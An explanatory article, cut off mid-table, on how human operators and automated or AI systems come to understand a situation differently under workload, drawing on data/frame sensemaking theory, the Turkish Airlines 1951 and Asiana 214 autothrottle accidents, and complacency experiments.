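# How human operators and AI systems come to understand a situation differently under workload, and why the difference goes unnoticed

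## What a frame is and when two frames fail to match

People who work with automated systems often understand a task in one way while the system processes it in another. A pilot may believe that the autothrottle is holding the aircraft's speed when it is only holding a power setting. A manager may ask a language model for a "clearer" report, meaning a shorter one, and get more pages of explanation. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have studied such gaps in cockpits and elsewhere for decades, and computer scientists now encounter them in AI decision aids. The gap has no agreed name. Aviation researchers write about mode confusion and automation surprise, while designers of AI tools write about conceptual misalignment. These terms overlap but are not synonyms. "Frame mismatch" is a convenient term for all of them, though it is not established in research.

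COVID-19 exposure-notification apps are a simple case. They commonly calculated a risk score from how much the Bluetooth signal between two phones had weakened, how long the contact lasted and how infectious the other person was likely to be. People who got an alert wanted to know whether they had worn masks, been indoors or had any ventilation. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, cite interviews with users of Canada's COVID Alert app, who supplemented its notices with this kind of reasoning. The score did not account for masks and users could not see the signal strength, so an app and its user could both rate the same afternoon as high risk for almost entirely different reasons.

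### How data and frames shape each other

A frame is the account of a situation that determines which facts are relevant, what they mean and what to expect next. The idea comes from research on sensemaking, which is how people work out what is going on, often after something has surprised them. The psychologist Gary Klein introduced the data/frame theory with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman in 2006, according to *Data-Frame Theory* on his website. A frame can be a story, a map, an organisational diagram or a script, as *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* explains, and everyone starts with one, even if it has little detail.

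The theory's main claim is that facts and frames shape each other. One or two early facts act as anchors and bring a frame to mind. The frame then guides the search for more facts, separates signal from noise and determines what each new fact means. In *FOCUS*, a three-year project for the US Army, Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) distinguish six things people do with frames. Most of the time people elaborate the frame by adding detail. When a fact violates an expectation, they may question the frame or preserve it by explaining the fact away. They can also compare rival frames, look for a frame when they have none, or reframe by setting new anchors and returning to facts they had dismissed as noise.

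In one incident that Sieck and colleagues collected, a frame kept American peacekeepers from seeing why their plan was failing. In the spring of 2002 they were escorting Serb college students in Kosovo to class by bus, with one armoured vehicle in front and another behind. The escort was expensive, so the commander cut it to one vehicle and then to none, and offered aerial surveillance instead. To reassure the students, his staff showed them drone video and had them wave at the aircraft and watch themselves on the monitors. The number of riders, which the commander followed in his daily briefing, fell from between 60 and 80 a day to between 50 and 60, and then to 10. The students' mothers were deciding whether they went to college, but the Americans assumed that college students make that decision themselves. The staff took a long time to find out about the mothers' role, and a cultural adviser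 of Serb birth missed it too. They could see from the falling count that something was wrong, but they could explain it within their frame as nervousness among the students, and nobody was collecting facts about parents.

The researchers later gave this story, without its ending, to laypeople, trained novices and officers with field experience. Most participants (73%) identified the drop in riders as the central problem, but far fewer questioned the frame. In the field group, 23% asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with 10% of the laypeople and 4% of the novices. The field group was also more likely to ask who was really making the decision (23%, compared with 5% of the laypeople and 9% of the novices). Only three people in the whole experiment thought of the family, which was the answer, and field experience made no difference to that.

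*A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* calls the theory the account with the most traction among people who study decisions under real working conditions. Its evidence base is narrower than this suggests. The theory grew out of interviews, think-aloud sessions and collected incidents, including 14 stories of getting lost while driving that the researchers gathered from their own colleagues. Sieck and colleagues call the six activities necessary and sufficient only for the sensemaking they had observed themselves. The theory describes well what people do with a frame, but it does not predict when a given person will question one. Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) went a little further in *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, which analyzed 23 cases. In their model, a person builds a narrative as a chain of steps and judges whether each step is plausible. If that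 is right, a wrong frame can feel sound for a long time, because each step may be plausible on its own.

### What a machine frame consists of

A machine frame consists of the inputs, categories, goal and assumptions by which a system processes a situation. The term does not imply that the system has a mind. To avoid that implication, Schrills and Franke reserve "cognitive frame" for people, who set purposes for themselves, and call the counterpart in machines the "machine algorithm". They also count inputs separately, so in their scheme the exposure app's problem is inadequate input, not a clash of frames. But there is good reason to include inputs in the machine frame, because a frame determines which facts count, and a fact that never reaches the system cannot count, whatever goal the designers gave it.

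A rule-based autopilot has the frame that is easiest to read, because engineers wrote it down. Its inputs are sensor readings and the targets the crew has selected. Its categories are modes, which are states of an automated system in which the same input or event produces a particular behaviour. In an integrated system of the kind the Flight Safety Foundation describes, the autopilot moves the elevator (the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down) and the autothrust system moves the throttles. Depending on the mode, the elevator may hold an airspeed, an altitude, a rate of descent or the path to the runway. *An extra set of hands*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, explains that an autothrottle works in either speed or thrust mode. In speed mode it adjusts the engines to hold a target airspeed. In thrust mode it holds a power setting, and the airspeed then depends on what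 the pilot or the autopilot does with the elevator. The design relies on the crew knowing which modes are active.

People choose a trained classifier's inputs and labels, and the training data supply the rest of its frame. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for diagnosing skin cancer. Its model maps an image of a mole onto seven visual concepts, such as streaks or a pigment network, and derives a diagnosis from them. The image is the input, and the seven concepts and the list of diagnoses are the categories. The goal of training is to reproduce the labels in the training set, on the assumption that new images resemble the old ones. Because the model takes only the image as input, it cannot use a patient's remark that the mole has grown since last month.

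Zheng and colleagues also wrote the data/frame loop as a procedure, which helps to locate where two parties differ. An extraction function $f$ picks out evidence $E$ from the raw information $I$. A retrieval function $r$ uses that evidence to retrieve a set of candidate hypotheses, which serve as frames. A scoring function $s(E, H)$ rates from 0 to 1 how well each hypothesis $H$ explains the evidence. If the best score reaches a threshold $\delta$, the search stops; if not, the next round adds evidence, hypotheses or both. A doctor and a classifier can look at the same mole and differ in $f$ (what they pick out), in $r$ (which diagnoses come up at all) or in $s$ (how they weigh the signs). If they differ only in $\delta$, they have the same account of the mole but different standards for how sure one has to be. In this procedure, $f$ does not depend on the hypotheses already under consideration,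 although that dependence is central to the original theory. The staff in Kosovo, for example, looked at students because they already believed that students were deciding. The prototype is a proof of concept that its designers had not yet tested with dermatologists.

A language model is harder to describe in these terms, because much of its frame forms only when someone makes a request. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026) give the example of someone asking an AI agent to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The requester has in mind less text and bold shapes, but the agent returns bright colours and cartoons, which also fit the wording of the request. The inputs are the prompt, the existing poster and whatever else the system can retrieve. The categories are the associations that training has attached to words like "appealing", and the goal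 is some reading of the request, combined with the developer's standing instructions. The assumptions are the defaults that fill in everything the requester left out. *Alignment Games* describes such a frame by its attributes, their possible and preferred values, the relations and constraints among them, what the frame optimises, how much weight each element has and the broader concept that organises the whole. For an AI system, the paper presents this as a working description that may not match the model's internal state. Users have to infer a language model's frame from its output, whereas an engineer can look up an autopilot's frame in a manual.

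### Mismatch, divergence and the world

A frame mismatch is a difference between the operator's frame and the machine frame that could change what should be done. Without that condition, every pair of frames would be mismatched, since no two are identical. A driver who thinks in minutes on the road and a route planner that computes an arrival time represent the trip differently, but the difference doesn't change what the driver should do. Subramonyam and colleagues similarly note that a small difference over a safety requirement can change the result, while a large one in background associations may change nothing.

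Divergence is a frame mismatch that has persisted or grown until it affects actions or outcomes. It is unnoticed as long as the operator has not recognised it and the machine has not signalled it. The word has a narrower meaning in aviation. Silva and Hansman (2016), in *Divergence Between the Human State Assumption and Actual Aircraft System State*, define it as an inconsistency between what the operator assumes about the state of the system and its actual state, substantial enough to have consequential effects on the outcome. This definition suits the aircraft accidents it was developed for, because an autothrottle either is or is not holding the speed, and a crew can be wrong about which. The mismatch in the poster example is not about a fact of this kind, so the wider definition also covers differences over goals and relevance, where neither side need be mistaken. These differences are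 harder to establish. An investigator can check a crew's belief about a mode against a recorded fact, but a difference over what "appealing" means leaves much more to interpretation.

Silva and Hansman compare a belief with the machine's real state. The wider definition compares two frames, either of which can be wrong about the world. Suppose an exposure app registers a long, close contact between two neighbours who sat for an hour on opposite sides of a thin wall. A user who remembers spending the evening alone is right, and the app's score is wrong. A user who thinks the alert is about yesterday's bus ride disagrees with the app, and both are wrong. Suppose instead that the real exposure happened on that bus, from a passenger without a phone. The app shows nothing and the user feels safe, so their frames match but both are wrong, which is why making two frames match does not necessarily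 make either one more accurate.

### Mode confusion, automation surprise and workload

Mode confusion is the form of frame mismatch that researchers know best. Rosenkrans (2008), reporting on a US government and industry working group on cockpit automation, quotes a description in which a crew may either believe the system is in a different mode from the actual one, or know the mode but have a poor mental model of what the automation does in it. A clearer mode display helps a crew that has the wrong mode in mind, but it does little for a crew that misunderstands what the mode does, because it only confirms which mode the crew already believes is active.

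An automation surprise occurs when the crew expects the automation to command one behaviour and it commands another. Because the event contradicts the operator's expectation, it may reveal a mismatch between frames. The most useful surprises are diagnostic cues, observations that are much more likely under one frame than under another. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* treats most surprises as a nuisance, but as a major problem when the aircraft's path violates airspace or operational limits. A Flight Safety Foundation task force counted inadequate crew interaction with automatic flight systems as a causal factor in 20% of 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997.

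Surprises also create extra work, as Decision Research notes, just when the crew has to rethink the situation. Workload means the demands of all current tasks relative to the operator's capacity to meet them. Cognitive load is a narrower term for the share of a person's attention and working memory in use at a given moment. Someone doing a hard sum in a quiet room with no deadline has a high cognitive load but a modest workload.

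### What frame mismatch is not

Psychologists also use "framing" for an effect of wording, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses, such as lives saved or lives lost. In a frame mismatch, by contrast, the two sides differ over which facts belong in the description.

Poor situation awareness is closely related to a frame mismatch. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research needs, gives the standard definition of situation awareness in three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting how they will develop. A pilot sees the airspeed falling (level 1), understands that the aircraft is too slow for its approach (level 2) and expects it to lose lift (level 3). These levels describe how well one party understands the world, whereas a mismatch is a difference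 between two parties. A pilot with an excellent grasp of weather, terrain and traffic can still differ from the autopilot about what the autopilot is controlling. The two ideas overlap because the National Academies count an operator's understanding of the AI system as part of situation awareness. By that standard, every unnoticed divergence is also a failure of awareness.

Trust is misplaced when an operator relies on a system too much or too little. A doctor can rely on a classifier exactly as much as its accuracy warrants and still misunderstand what it classifies. Trust affects this understanding indirectly because, as the National Academies point out, it influences where people direct their attention and therefore what they have a chance to notice.

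The remaining sign, disagreement over an answer, is a poor guide to whether two frames match, even though most people would look for it first. Frames can match or differ, and so can recommendations, which gives four combinations. The table illustrates them with invented cases involving a dermatologist and an image classifier like the one Zheng and colleagues built.

| Frames | Recommendations | Example | What the doctor sees |
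|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Both treat an irregular pigment network as a sign of melanoma and favour a biopsy. | Agreement |
| Same | Different | Both weigh the same signs in the same way, but the doctor sets a lower bar for a biopsy. | A dispute over how sure to be |
| Different | Different | The patient reports rapid growth, so the doctor wants a biopsy. The classifier has only the image and rates the mole benign. | A dispute whose cause is still to find |
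| Different | Same | The doctor wants a biopsy because of the growth. The classifier's output favours one because its model has mapped a pen mark on the skin onto "streaks". | Agreement |

When the recommendations differ, the doctor has a reason to ask why, though she may override the classifier without finding out. When the frames differ but the recommendations agree, she sees the same output she would see if the frames matched, so nothing in it indicates that they differ.

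Agreement on a recommendation is a weak check on whether two frames match, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the frames differ in 10% of cases, and that they lead to the same recommendation 95% of the time when they match and 70% of the time when they differ. A disagreement then raises the chance that the frames differ from 10% to 40%, but an agreement lowers it only to about 7.6%. In 70% of the cases where the frames differ, the recommendations still agree, so nobody has a reason to look for the mismatch.

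A mismatch can do harm even when it doesn't change the recommendation. It may do none for this biopsy, but the doctor now counts the classifier's output as a second opinion in favour of melanoma, when it reflects a pen mark. She therefore goes into the next decision about this patient more confident than her evidence allows. The same mismatch could also lead to a wrong recommendation for another patient who has a pen mark and a harmless mole.

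## Two landing accidents in which crew and autothrottle diverged

At Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013, airline pilots approaching to land believed the autothrottle was maintaining their speed. It was not, and both aircraft became too slow and crashed short of the runway. The accidents are a good test of the definitions because flight recorders logged the mode changes and the loss of speed almost to the second. The pilots' beliefs are harder to establish, especially for Amsterdam, where nobody in the cockpit survived.

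### Turkish Airlines 1951

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, crashed into a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Schiphol airport on 25 February 2009. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The captain, who was instructing, had almost 11,000 hours on the 737. The first officer, who was flying, had long air force experience but was new to the 737. The third pilot was observing.

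The 737 has two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. According to the Dutch Safety Board's official report, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left one gave a height of −8 feet during the approach. The system did not register this as an error, so the autothrottle kept using the left altimeter, while the autopilot, which the crew had set to the right-hand system, used the correct height from the right one.

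Just before touchdown, an autothrottle in "retard flare" mode pulls the thrust levers back to idle. The mode normally comes on below 27 feet. According to Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009) for the Safety Board, the flaps must also be well out and the flight guidance must no longer be holding a constant altitude. The false reading had already met the height condition, and the flaps were out. When the crew left 2,000 feet for the final descent, they met the last condition, and the levers went to idle.

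The crew wanted idle thrust at that moment because they had to descend and slow down at the same time. Air traffic control had turned them towards the runway late and kept them at 2,000 feet, which left them above the glidepath, the radio beam that slopes down to the runway. For about 70 seconds, by Dekker's count, the aircraft behaved just as they would have expected with a working autothrottle.

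| Point in the approach | What the crew took to be happening | What the automation was doing, and on what input | What the crew could see or hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 8,000 ft, ten minutes out | The left altimeter had a problem, which probably did not matter with the right autopilot flying | The autothrottle was taking its height from the left altimeter | A landing gear horn that made no sense at that height; a false height on the captain's display |
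| Leaving 2,000 ft | The autothrottle had cut the power so that they could go down and slow down | Autothrottle in retard flare, on a height of −8 ft; autopilot descending to the glidepath, on the correct height | "RETARD" on both displays; levers at idle; speed falling as planned |
| 750 ft | The autothrottle would hold the selected 144 knots | Autothrottle still at idle; autopilot raising the nose to stay on the glidepath | Speed dropping below 144 knots; "RETARD" unchanged |
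| Between 750 and 460 ft | No sign that their view had changed | As before | At 126 knots, a flashing frame around the airspeed; the nose far too high |
| 460 ft | The aircraft was close to a stall | Autothrottle still on; it pulled the levers back after the first officer had pushed them forward | The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column shortly before a stall |
| About 350 ft, nine seconds later | They needed full power | Autothrottle off | Levers fully forward, with the aircraft already stalled |

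The entries on what the crew believed are a reconstruction from their voices, actions and training, and training is the strongest evidence. According to Dekker, nothing in 737 pilots' training or manuals revealed that the autothrottle always uses the left altimeter, whichever autopilot is flying. A crew who knew about the altimeter fault and chose the right autopilot could reasonably think they had isolated the problem. Boeing knew of the danger. In 2004 it had added a warning to its Dispatch Deviation Guide, a manual for use before departure, against using the associated autopilot or autothrottle for landing when a radio altimeter was inoperative. The Safety Board thought Boeing should have told pilots directly. Boeing answered that an in-flight checklist has to start from a fault the crew can readily identify, and that this fault set off no alert. That is a fair point about checklists,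 but without an alert, a crew also had no prompt to suspect the autothrottle.

The word "RETARD" on the display gave the crew little help because two of the 737's autothrottle modes share that label. In the descent mode, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers to idle, then normally enters a state in which it protects a minimum speed and lets the pilots push the levers forward by hand. In the flare mode, it doesn't protect a minimum speed, and it pulls the levers back if anyone advances them. An expert might have noticed that after the crew's last selection the display should have read "MCP SPD", the label for holding the selected speed. Dekker doubts that a pilot on his 17th leg in a 737 would have readily recalled this. His argument is weaker for the captain, though the captain was teaching at the same time.

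This crew had to notice what Dekker calls a non-event, something that fails to happen. The aircraft did not stop slowing down, and the mode label did not change. Most automation surprises start instead with an aircraft doing something odd. The crew also had little attention to spare, because during the roughly 30 seconds in which the speed decayed below 144 knots, they were completing the landing checklist and the runway was coming into view. Dekker describes such work as interleaved, meaning that pilots switch back and forth between tasks. Meanwhile, the autopilot kept the aircraft on the glidepath by raising the nose, so one of the things pilots check most on an approach looked normal.

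The Safety Board and Dekker agree on most of these facts but weigh them differently. The Board blamed the false altimeter reading for the loss of thrust. It also found that the crew had failed to monitor speed and pitch, and that they should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet because they had not finished preparing to land. Dekker found no persuasive evidence that they were rushed. The wheels were down and the flaps partly out before the aircraft had lined up with the runway, and only the final flap setting and the checklist remained. The Board's rule has the clear advantage that it does not depend on anyone understanding the autothrottle, and it applies at 1,000 feet, when the speed had not yet fallen below 144 knots.

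The stall warning did not end the divergence between the crew and the autothrottle. The first officer immediately pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain then took over control, which the Board assumes interrupted him. The autothrottle pulled the levers back. The pilots now knew that the aircraft was too slow, but they may still not have known why, or that the autothrottle would reduce the thrust again after they increased it.

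### Asiana 214

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 291 passengers died. The pilots survived, so investigators could ask them what they had believed. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was learning the 777. The pilot monitoring, who sat beside him, was an instructor on his first flight in that role, and a relief first officer watched from behind. The runway's glidepath beam was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye.

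The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the official account in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reproduces the report's chronology at length. Air traffic control had asked the crew to keep 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, and by that point they were about 400 feet too high. Like the Turkish crew, they had to lose height and speed at the same time.

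The pilot flying selected flight level change, a mode in which the aircraft climbs or descends to the altitude the pilot has set. He apparently expected idle thrust and a steeper descent. But less than a minute earlier he had set 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if the landing was abandoned, and the aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the automation began a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This override put the autothrottle into hold mode, in which it does not move the levers or control speed.

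| Local time, height and speed | What the crew took to be happening | What the automation was doing, and on what input | What the crew could see or hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:26, about 1,550 ft, 172 knots | The pilot flying probably expected a faster descent at idle | Adding thrust to climb to the selected 3,000 ft | New mode labels; levers moving forward; nose rising |
| 11:26:33, about 1,400 ft | The autothrottle would take over the speed again once he let go of the levers | In hold mode because of the override; no control of speed | "HOLD" on the displays, with a green box around it for ten seconds |
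| 11:27:15, 500 ft, 137 knots | The approach was coming right | Hold mode | Speed exactly on target and runway lights showing slightly high, but levers at idle and a descent of 1,200 ft a minute |
| 11:27:23, about 340 ft, below 132 knots | The autothrottle was keeping the speed | Hold mode | Speed below the reference for landing; within a second, lights showing slightly low |
| 11:27:32, 200 ft, about 120 knots | The monitoring pilot thought that the autothrottle might not be working | Hold mode | Lights showing far too low |
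| 11:27:43, below 100 ft | The aircraft was too slow, and the monitoring pilot pushed the levers forward | Out of hold mode about a second later | A caution chime four seconds earlier; the stick shaker three seconds later |

The aircraft struck the seawall at 11:27:50. None of the three pilots had noticed the change to hold mode. The pilot flying had not called out his selection of flight level change, as the airline's procedures required, and the monitoring pilot was busy with the flaps in the same few seconds. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) quotes the NTSB investigator William Bramble, who cites decades of research in which people monitor automated values less as their manual work increases.

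Asiana's rules required crews to decide at 500 feet whether the approach was stable. At that height the airspeed was briefly correct because it was falling through the 137-knot target, and the Flight Safety Foundation calls the indications at that point deceptive. A pilot who glanced at the speed could not tell whether the aircraft was holding 137 knots or slowing through it. The pilot could tell from the thrust levers, which were at idle. The engines were at 24% of their rated fan speed, and a stable approach needed about 56%.

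On visual approaches, Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching off both flight directors (the guidance bars on the pilots' displays) and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. Having both switches off together, even briefly, would incidentally have returned the autothrottle to speed mode, and it would have held 137 knots. But the monitoring pilot mistakenly switched off only his colleague's, so the autothrottle did not return to speed mode.

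The pilot flying told investigators he believed that the autothrottle, while on, would always maintain the selected speed and would resume control after a manual override. He also thought it would add power automatically at a minimum speed, much as he remembered from the Airbus A320. The 777 did have such a protection, but hold mode disabled it. FlightGlobal reports that he was "astonished" when the autothrottle let the speed fall. He thought it didn't matter whether he had pressed the flight level change button, because he was flying by hand and the autothrottle was "always working". He might therefore have drawn no conclusion from the "HOLD" label even if he had read it.

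Some of Asiana's own instructors did not know this either. Investigators described roughly this sequence to four Asiana captains who instructed on the 777, and only two correctly predicted that the autothrottle would enter hold mode. One expected the levers to move forward again as soon as the pilot released them, and another did not know. Investigators also asked whether the autothrottle ever fails to protect against low speed. The chief pilot correctly named hold mode but said that the training course did not cover it. Three training captains also gave the right answer, but one of them had learned it only after the accident. A simulator instructor who had taught Asiana's pilots since 2006 had learned it in 2012 from an update to Boeing's manual.

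The gap in understanding went beyond one airline. In an Informa Markets article, a participant in the NTSB's final meeting on the accident recalls that the head of 777 training at a large US carrier thought pilots had understood the feature poorly. Four years after the crash, the participant asked a United Airlines captain about it in flight and got the wrong answer. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with the interviews. One ground instructor's account is harder to explain by a simple lack of training. He told the NTSB that he had warned a class about this exception and that the accident pilot was in it. A 2012 survey that Bramble cites suggests why a warning may not have been enough. The pilots surveyed estimated that they had learned about 42% of what they knew of the autoflight system on the job, and 60% did not feel comfortable with it until they had flown the line for about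 three months.

Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed. But according to KQED, the airline argued that the pilots had reasonably trusted the autothrottle, that the design should have kept the speed up in hold mode, and that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. The NTSB put the crew's actions first in its probable cause. It listed the system's complexity and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training as contributing factors.

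### False data and correct data

In both cockpits the pilots were wrong about what the autothrottle was doing, so both accidents fit even Silva and Hansman's narrow definition of divergence. The wider idea of a machine frame also helps locate the difference. In the Turkish 737 it was in an input, because the autothrottle was using a wrong height while the pilots were roughly right about theirs. In the Asiana 777 the altimeters, the selected altitude and the mode logic were all as they should have been, but the pilot misunderstood the logic.

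The two accidents call for different remedies. A cross-check between the two altimeters would have stopped the Turkish sequence at its source, and Dekker notes that the 737s in question lacked one. Such a check would not have helped Asiana, where there was no false reading to catch. A more explicit label would have helped the Turkish crew more than the Asiana crew, since "RETARD" covered two modes. But both autothrottles followed their design, the Turkish one after receiving a false height, and Dekker and the NTSB both found that manufacturers and trainers had not explained the system to pilots well enough.

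The accidents also show that a mismatch can exist long before the event that makes it dangerous. The Asiana pilot held his belief about the autothrottle before the flight, and on Dekker's account 737 pilots in general already held theirs about the left altimeter. On most flights these mismatches had no effect. They began to matter when the mode changed. Even then there was no divergence at first, because a correctly working autothrottle would also have kept the levers at or near idle. Divergence began when the speed fell below its target and the levers stayed where they were.

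The recordings give approximate lengths for each stage.

| Stage | Turkish Airlines 1951 | Asiana 214 |
|---|---|---|
| From the mode change until speed fell through its target | 70 seconds | 42 seconds |
| From then until a pilot recognised the low speed | 30 seconds | 17 seconds |
| From recognition until thrust went on and stayed on | 9 seconds | 11 seconds |

For the Turkish flight, recognition means the crew's response to the stick shaker. For Asiana, it means the moment the monitoring pilot saw that the speed was low. He recalled seeing 120 knots at about 200 feet, which matches the recorder. Bramble puts the delay for the pilot flying at 24 seconds or more. In both cases, the longest stage was the one in which the speed still looked normal, and little margin remained by the time it looked wrong. The NTSB calculated that Asiana's crew could have climbed away until about 11 seconds before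 impact. The monitoring pilot saw the low speed about 18 seconds before impact, so he had about seven seconds to act before it was too late to climb away.

### Silva and Hansman's eleven cases

Two accidents cannot show whether this pattern is common. Silva and Hansman studied eleven accidents that involved confusion over automation modes. Eight concerned autothrottles, while the other three concerned different automated systems and ended in controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. These counts cover only the accidents they examined, so they don't give a rate for autothrottles in general.

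The process model built to compare the cases draws on established work by Christopher Wickens on how people process information, Mica Endsley on situation awareness and James Reason on human error. It follows how the operator processes inputs and forms an assumption about the state of the system, and how that assumption affects later steps. In the model, a cause of divergence is a failure of information processing that affects the assumption. The analyst looks for where processing failed and traces the effects forward.

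On the Turkish flight, such an analysis would begin with the inputs, since the crew had an ambiguous label, no alert about the autothrottle and, until 750 feet, a speed that looked right. On the Asiana flight, the label was unambiguous but none of the pilots took it in, and the pilot flying misunderstood the system, which would have affected how he interpreted anything he did take in. The model separates these cases well, but its weakness is the word "failure". If a pilot reasons correctly from a manual that leaves out the crucial connection, it is odd to say that his information processing failed, and Dekker would look for the cause in the manual. The model can include the omission as an input, but it still defines the cause by what went wrong in the operator's head.

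Abel (2018) later extended the same concept from pilots to air traffic controllers in *The causes and consequences of divergence between the air traffic controller state*.

### Hindsight and the flights that landed

Unlike someone reading a timeline of these accidents, the pilots did not know which readings to look at. A timeline also leaves out nearly all of what competed for their attention. Dekker distinguishes data that were physically available from data that someone could have observed given the displays, the competing tasks and what they knew. "HOLD" was available to Asiana's crew for more than a minute, but Albright, who is otherwise hard on them, points out that it was at the top of a crowded display, where other items compete for attention. On the Turkish flight, a gear horn had sounded for no good reason, and the controller's exchanges with other aircraft played over the cockpit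 loudspeaker for most of the approach.

Dekker goes further and argues that saying what a crew should have done explains nothing about what they did. He is right about explanation, but not every criticism of the crews depends on hindsight, because pilots know before every approach that they have to watch their airspeed. A board can fairly fault a crew for not doing so, but it still has to explain why two experienced crews failed to. Dekker admits that his own account can only be the most plausible one, because the data never fully determine why people acted as they did.

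Hindsight also makes ordinary decisions look reckless. Asiana's crew should have abandoned their unstable approach at 500 feet, but the NTSB cites industry figures showing that crews continue about 97% of such approaches to a landing. Continuing was therefore normal and cannot by itself explain why this flight crashed.

Another problem with learning from accidents is that they are selected for their outcome. Business & Commercial Aviation's *The Human Engine Interface* (2020) describes other crews who encountered the premature "RETARD". They noticed the label, the falling speed and the raised nose, disconnected the autothrottle and landed safely. These flights show that pilots could detect the mismatch, but judging whether the Turkish crew was unusually careless would require knowing how busy the other crews were and whether they too had wanted idle thrust at that moment.

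Suppose that the same altimeter fault pulls the thrust levers back on 100 approaches, and that the crew is still running a checklist on 60 of them. One of those 60 flights crashes, and none of the other 40 do. An investigator who studies only crashes would see a busy crew and miss the 59 busy crews that recovered. Even with all 100 flights, the difference in crash rates could easily be chance. Accident records can show how a divergence unfolds and which conditions were present. To learn which conditions make a divergence more likely, researchers also need data from flights that recovered, or experiments in which they set the workload themselves.

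## How workload and time pressure hold the operator's frame in place

Experimenters study workload by giving people extra tasks, less time or more automation, and then counting what they miss. Most of these experiments measure attention or accuracy. An operator's frame is harder to measure because the experimenter has to find out what the operator thought was happening.

### What load does to the data/frame cycle

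According to the data/frame theory, a person usually gives up a frame after noticing a fact that does not fit, taking it seriously, and finding a better explanation. High workload can interfere with each of these steps.

An operator with three tasks can check each source of information less often than an operator with one. Displays that rarely show anything new will probably be checked least, because tasks such as steering need constant attention. The operator's frame also affects which displays seem safe to neglect. A pilot who believes that the autothrottle is holding the speed has a reason to check the airspeed display less often, even though that display would show if the belief were wrong.

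Questioning a frame also takes working memory, because a person has to keep in mind the current account, at least one rival, and the facts that would tell them apart. In terms of Zheng and colleagues' procedure, a person under load may retrieve fewer candidate hypotheses or lower the threshold at which the search stops. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research indicating that the stress of time pressure can narrow perception and reduce vigilance, working memory and the use of available information. It also cites work on anchoring, in which people start from an initial answer and adjust away from it with effort. Under time pressure they may stop adjusting sooner and end up closer to where they started.

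Finally, a busy operator can put off asking whether the frame is right. Investigating an odd reading takes time right away and may lead nowhere, while explaining it away takes a moment. The operator can therefore keep the frame without deciding that it is correct. Meanwhile, the operator fits new facts into it, and the first odd reading becomes harder to recall.

### Narrowing, fixation and plan continuation

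Attentional narrowing means that a person under load takes in less from outside the main task. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) showed this in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy, by reducing people's workload. Their 24 participants did three tasks on one screen. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks and watched four gauges for readings out of range. When software took over one of the other two tasks, people responded faster to faults on the gauges. They also caught more faults, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The benefit shrank with practice, and each group had only six people.

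In fixation, a person stays with one fault or explanation and neglects or reinterprets everything else. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 whose crew concentrated on a cockpit light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. Anchoring on an AI's recommendation is a milder form of the same problem. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, summarised by Swaroop and colleagues, the recommendation anchored people less when they had more time for a task, and their answers reflected more of their own knowledge.

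Plan continuation means carrying on with a plan after the conditions that justified it have changed. The term describes what operators do, so their frame may still be accurate. Airline crews who know that their approach is unstable usually land anyway. Swaroop and colleagues found something similar on a small scale in their first experiment, in which 159 people solved logic puzzles in four five-minute shifts, with timers on the screen in alternate shifts. People who had worked with the timers kept working in much the same way after the timers were removed. The researchers suggest that participants had learned to work quickly and kept the habit, but practice alone might also have made them faster. Participants also had no warning that their way of working had become unsuitable, so the result is much weaker evidence of plan continuation than an experiment in which pilots flew on into worsening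 weather would be.

The same accident can involve all of these. To tell them apart, an investigator has to know what the operators saw, what they concluded from it and what they chose to do.

### The complacency experiments

Aviation researchers use "complacency" to mean poor monitoring of automation that seems to be working. NASA's manual for coding incident reports, which Parasuraman and colleagues quote, defines it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. This assumption is part of a frame, so experiments on complacency are a good place to look for evidence that workload keeps operators from revising their frames.

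Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the best-known experiments in 1993 and described their results as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Their Navy report from the previous year details the multi-task design. Twenty-four adults did the joystick and fuel tasks by hand while automation watched the gauges and corrected faults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the automation missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks, but also that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

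The automation was equally reliable throughout for some participants, and alternated between more and less reliable blocks for others. The 1993 experiments also included people whose only task was monitoring.

| Condition | Faults the automation caught per block | How well people caught the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Three tasks, constant high reliability | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | Detection stayed low |
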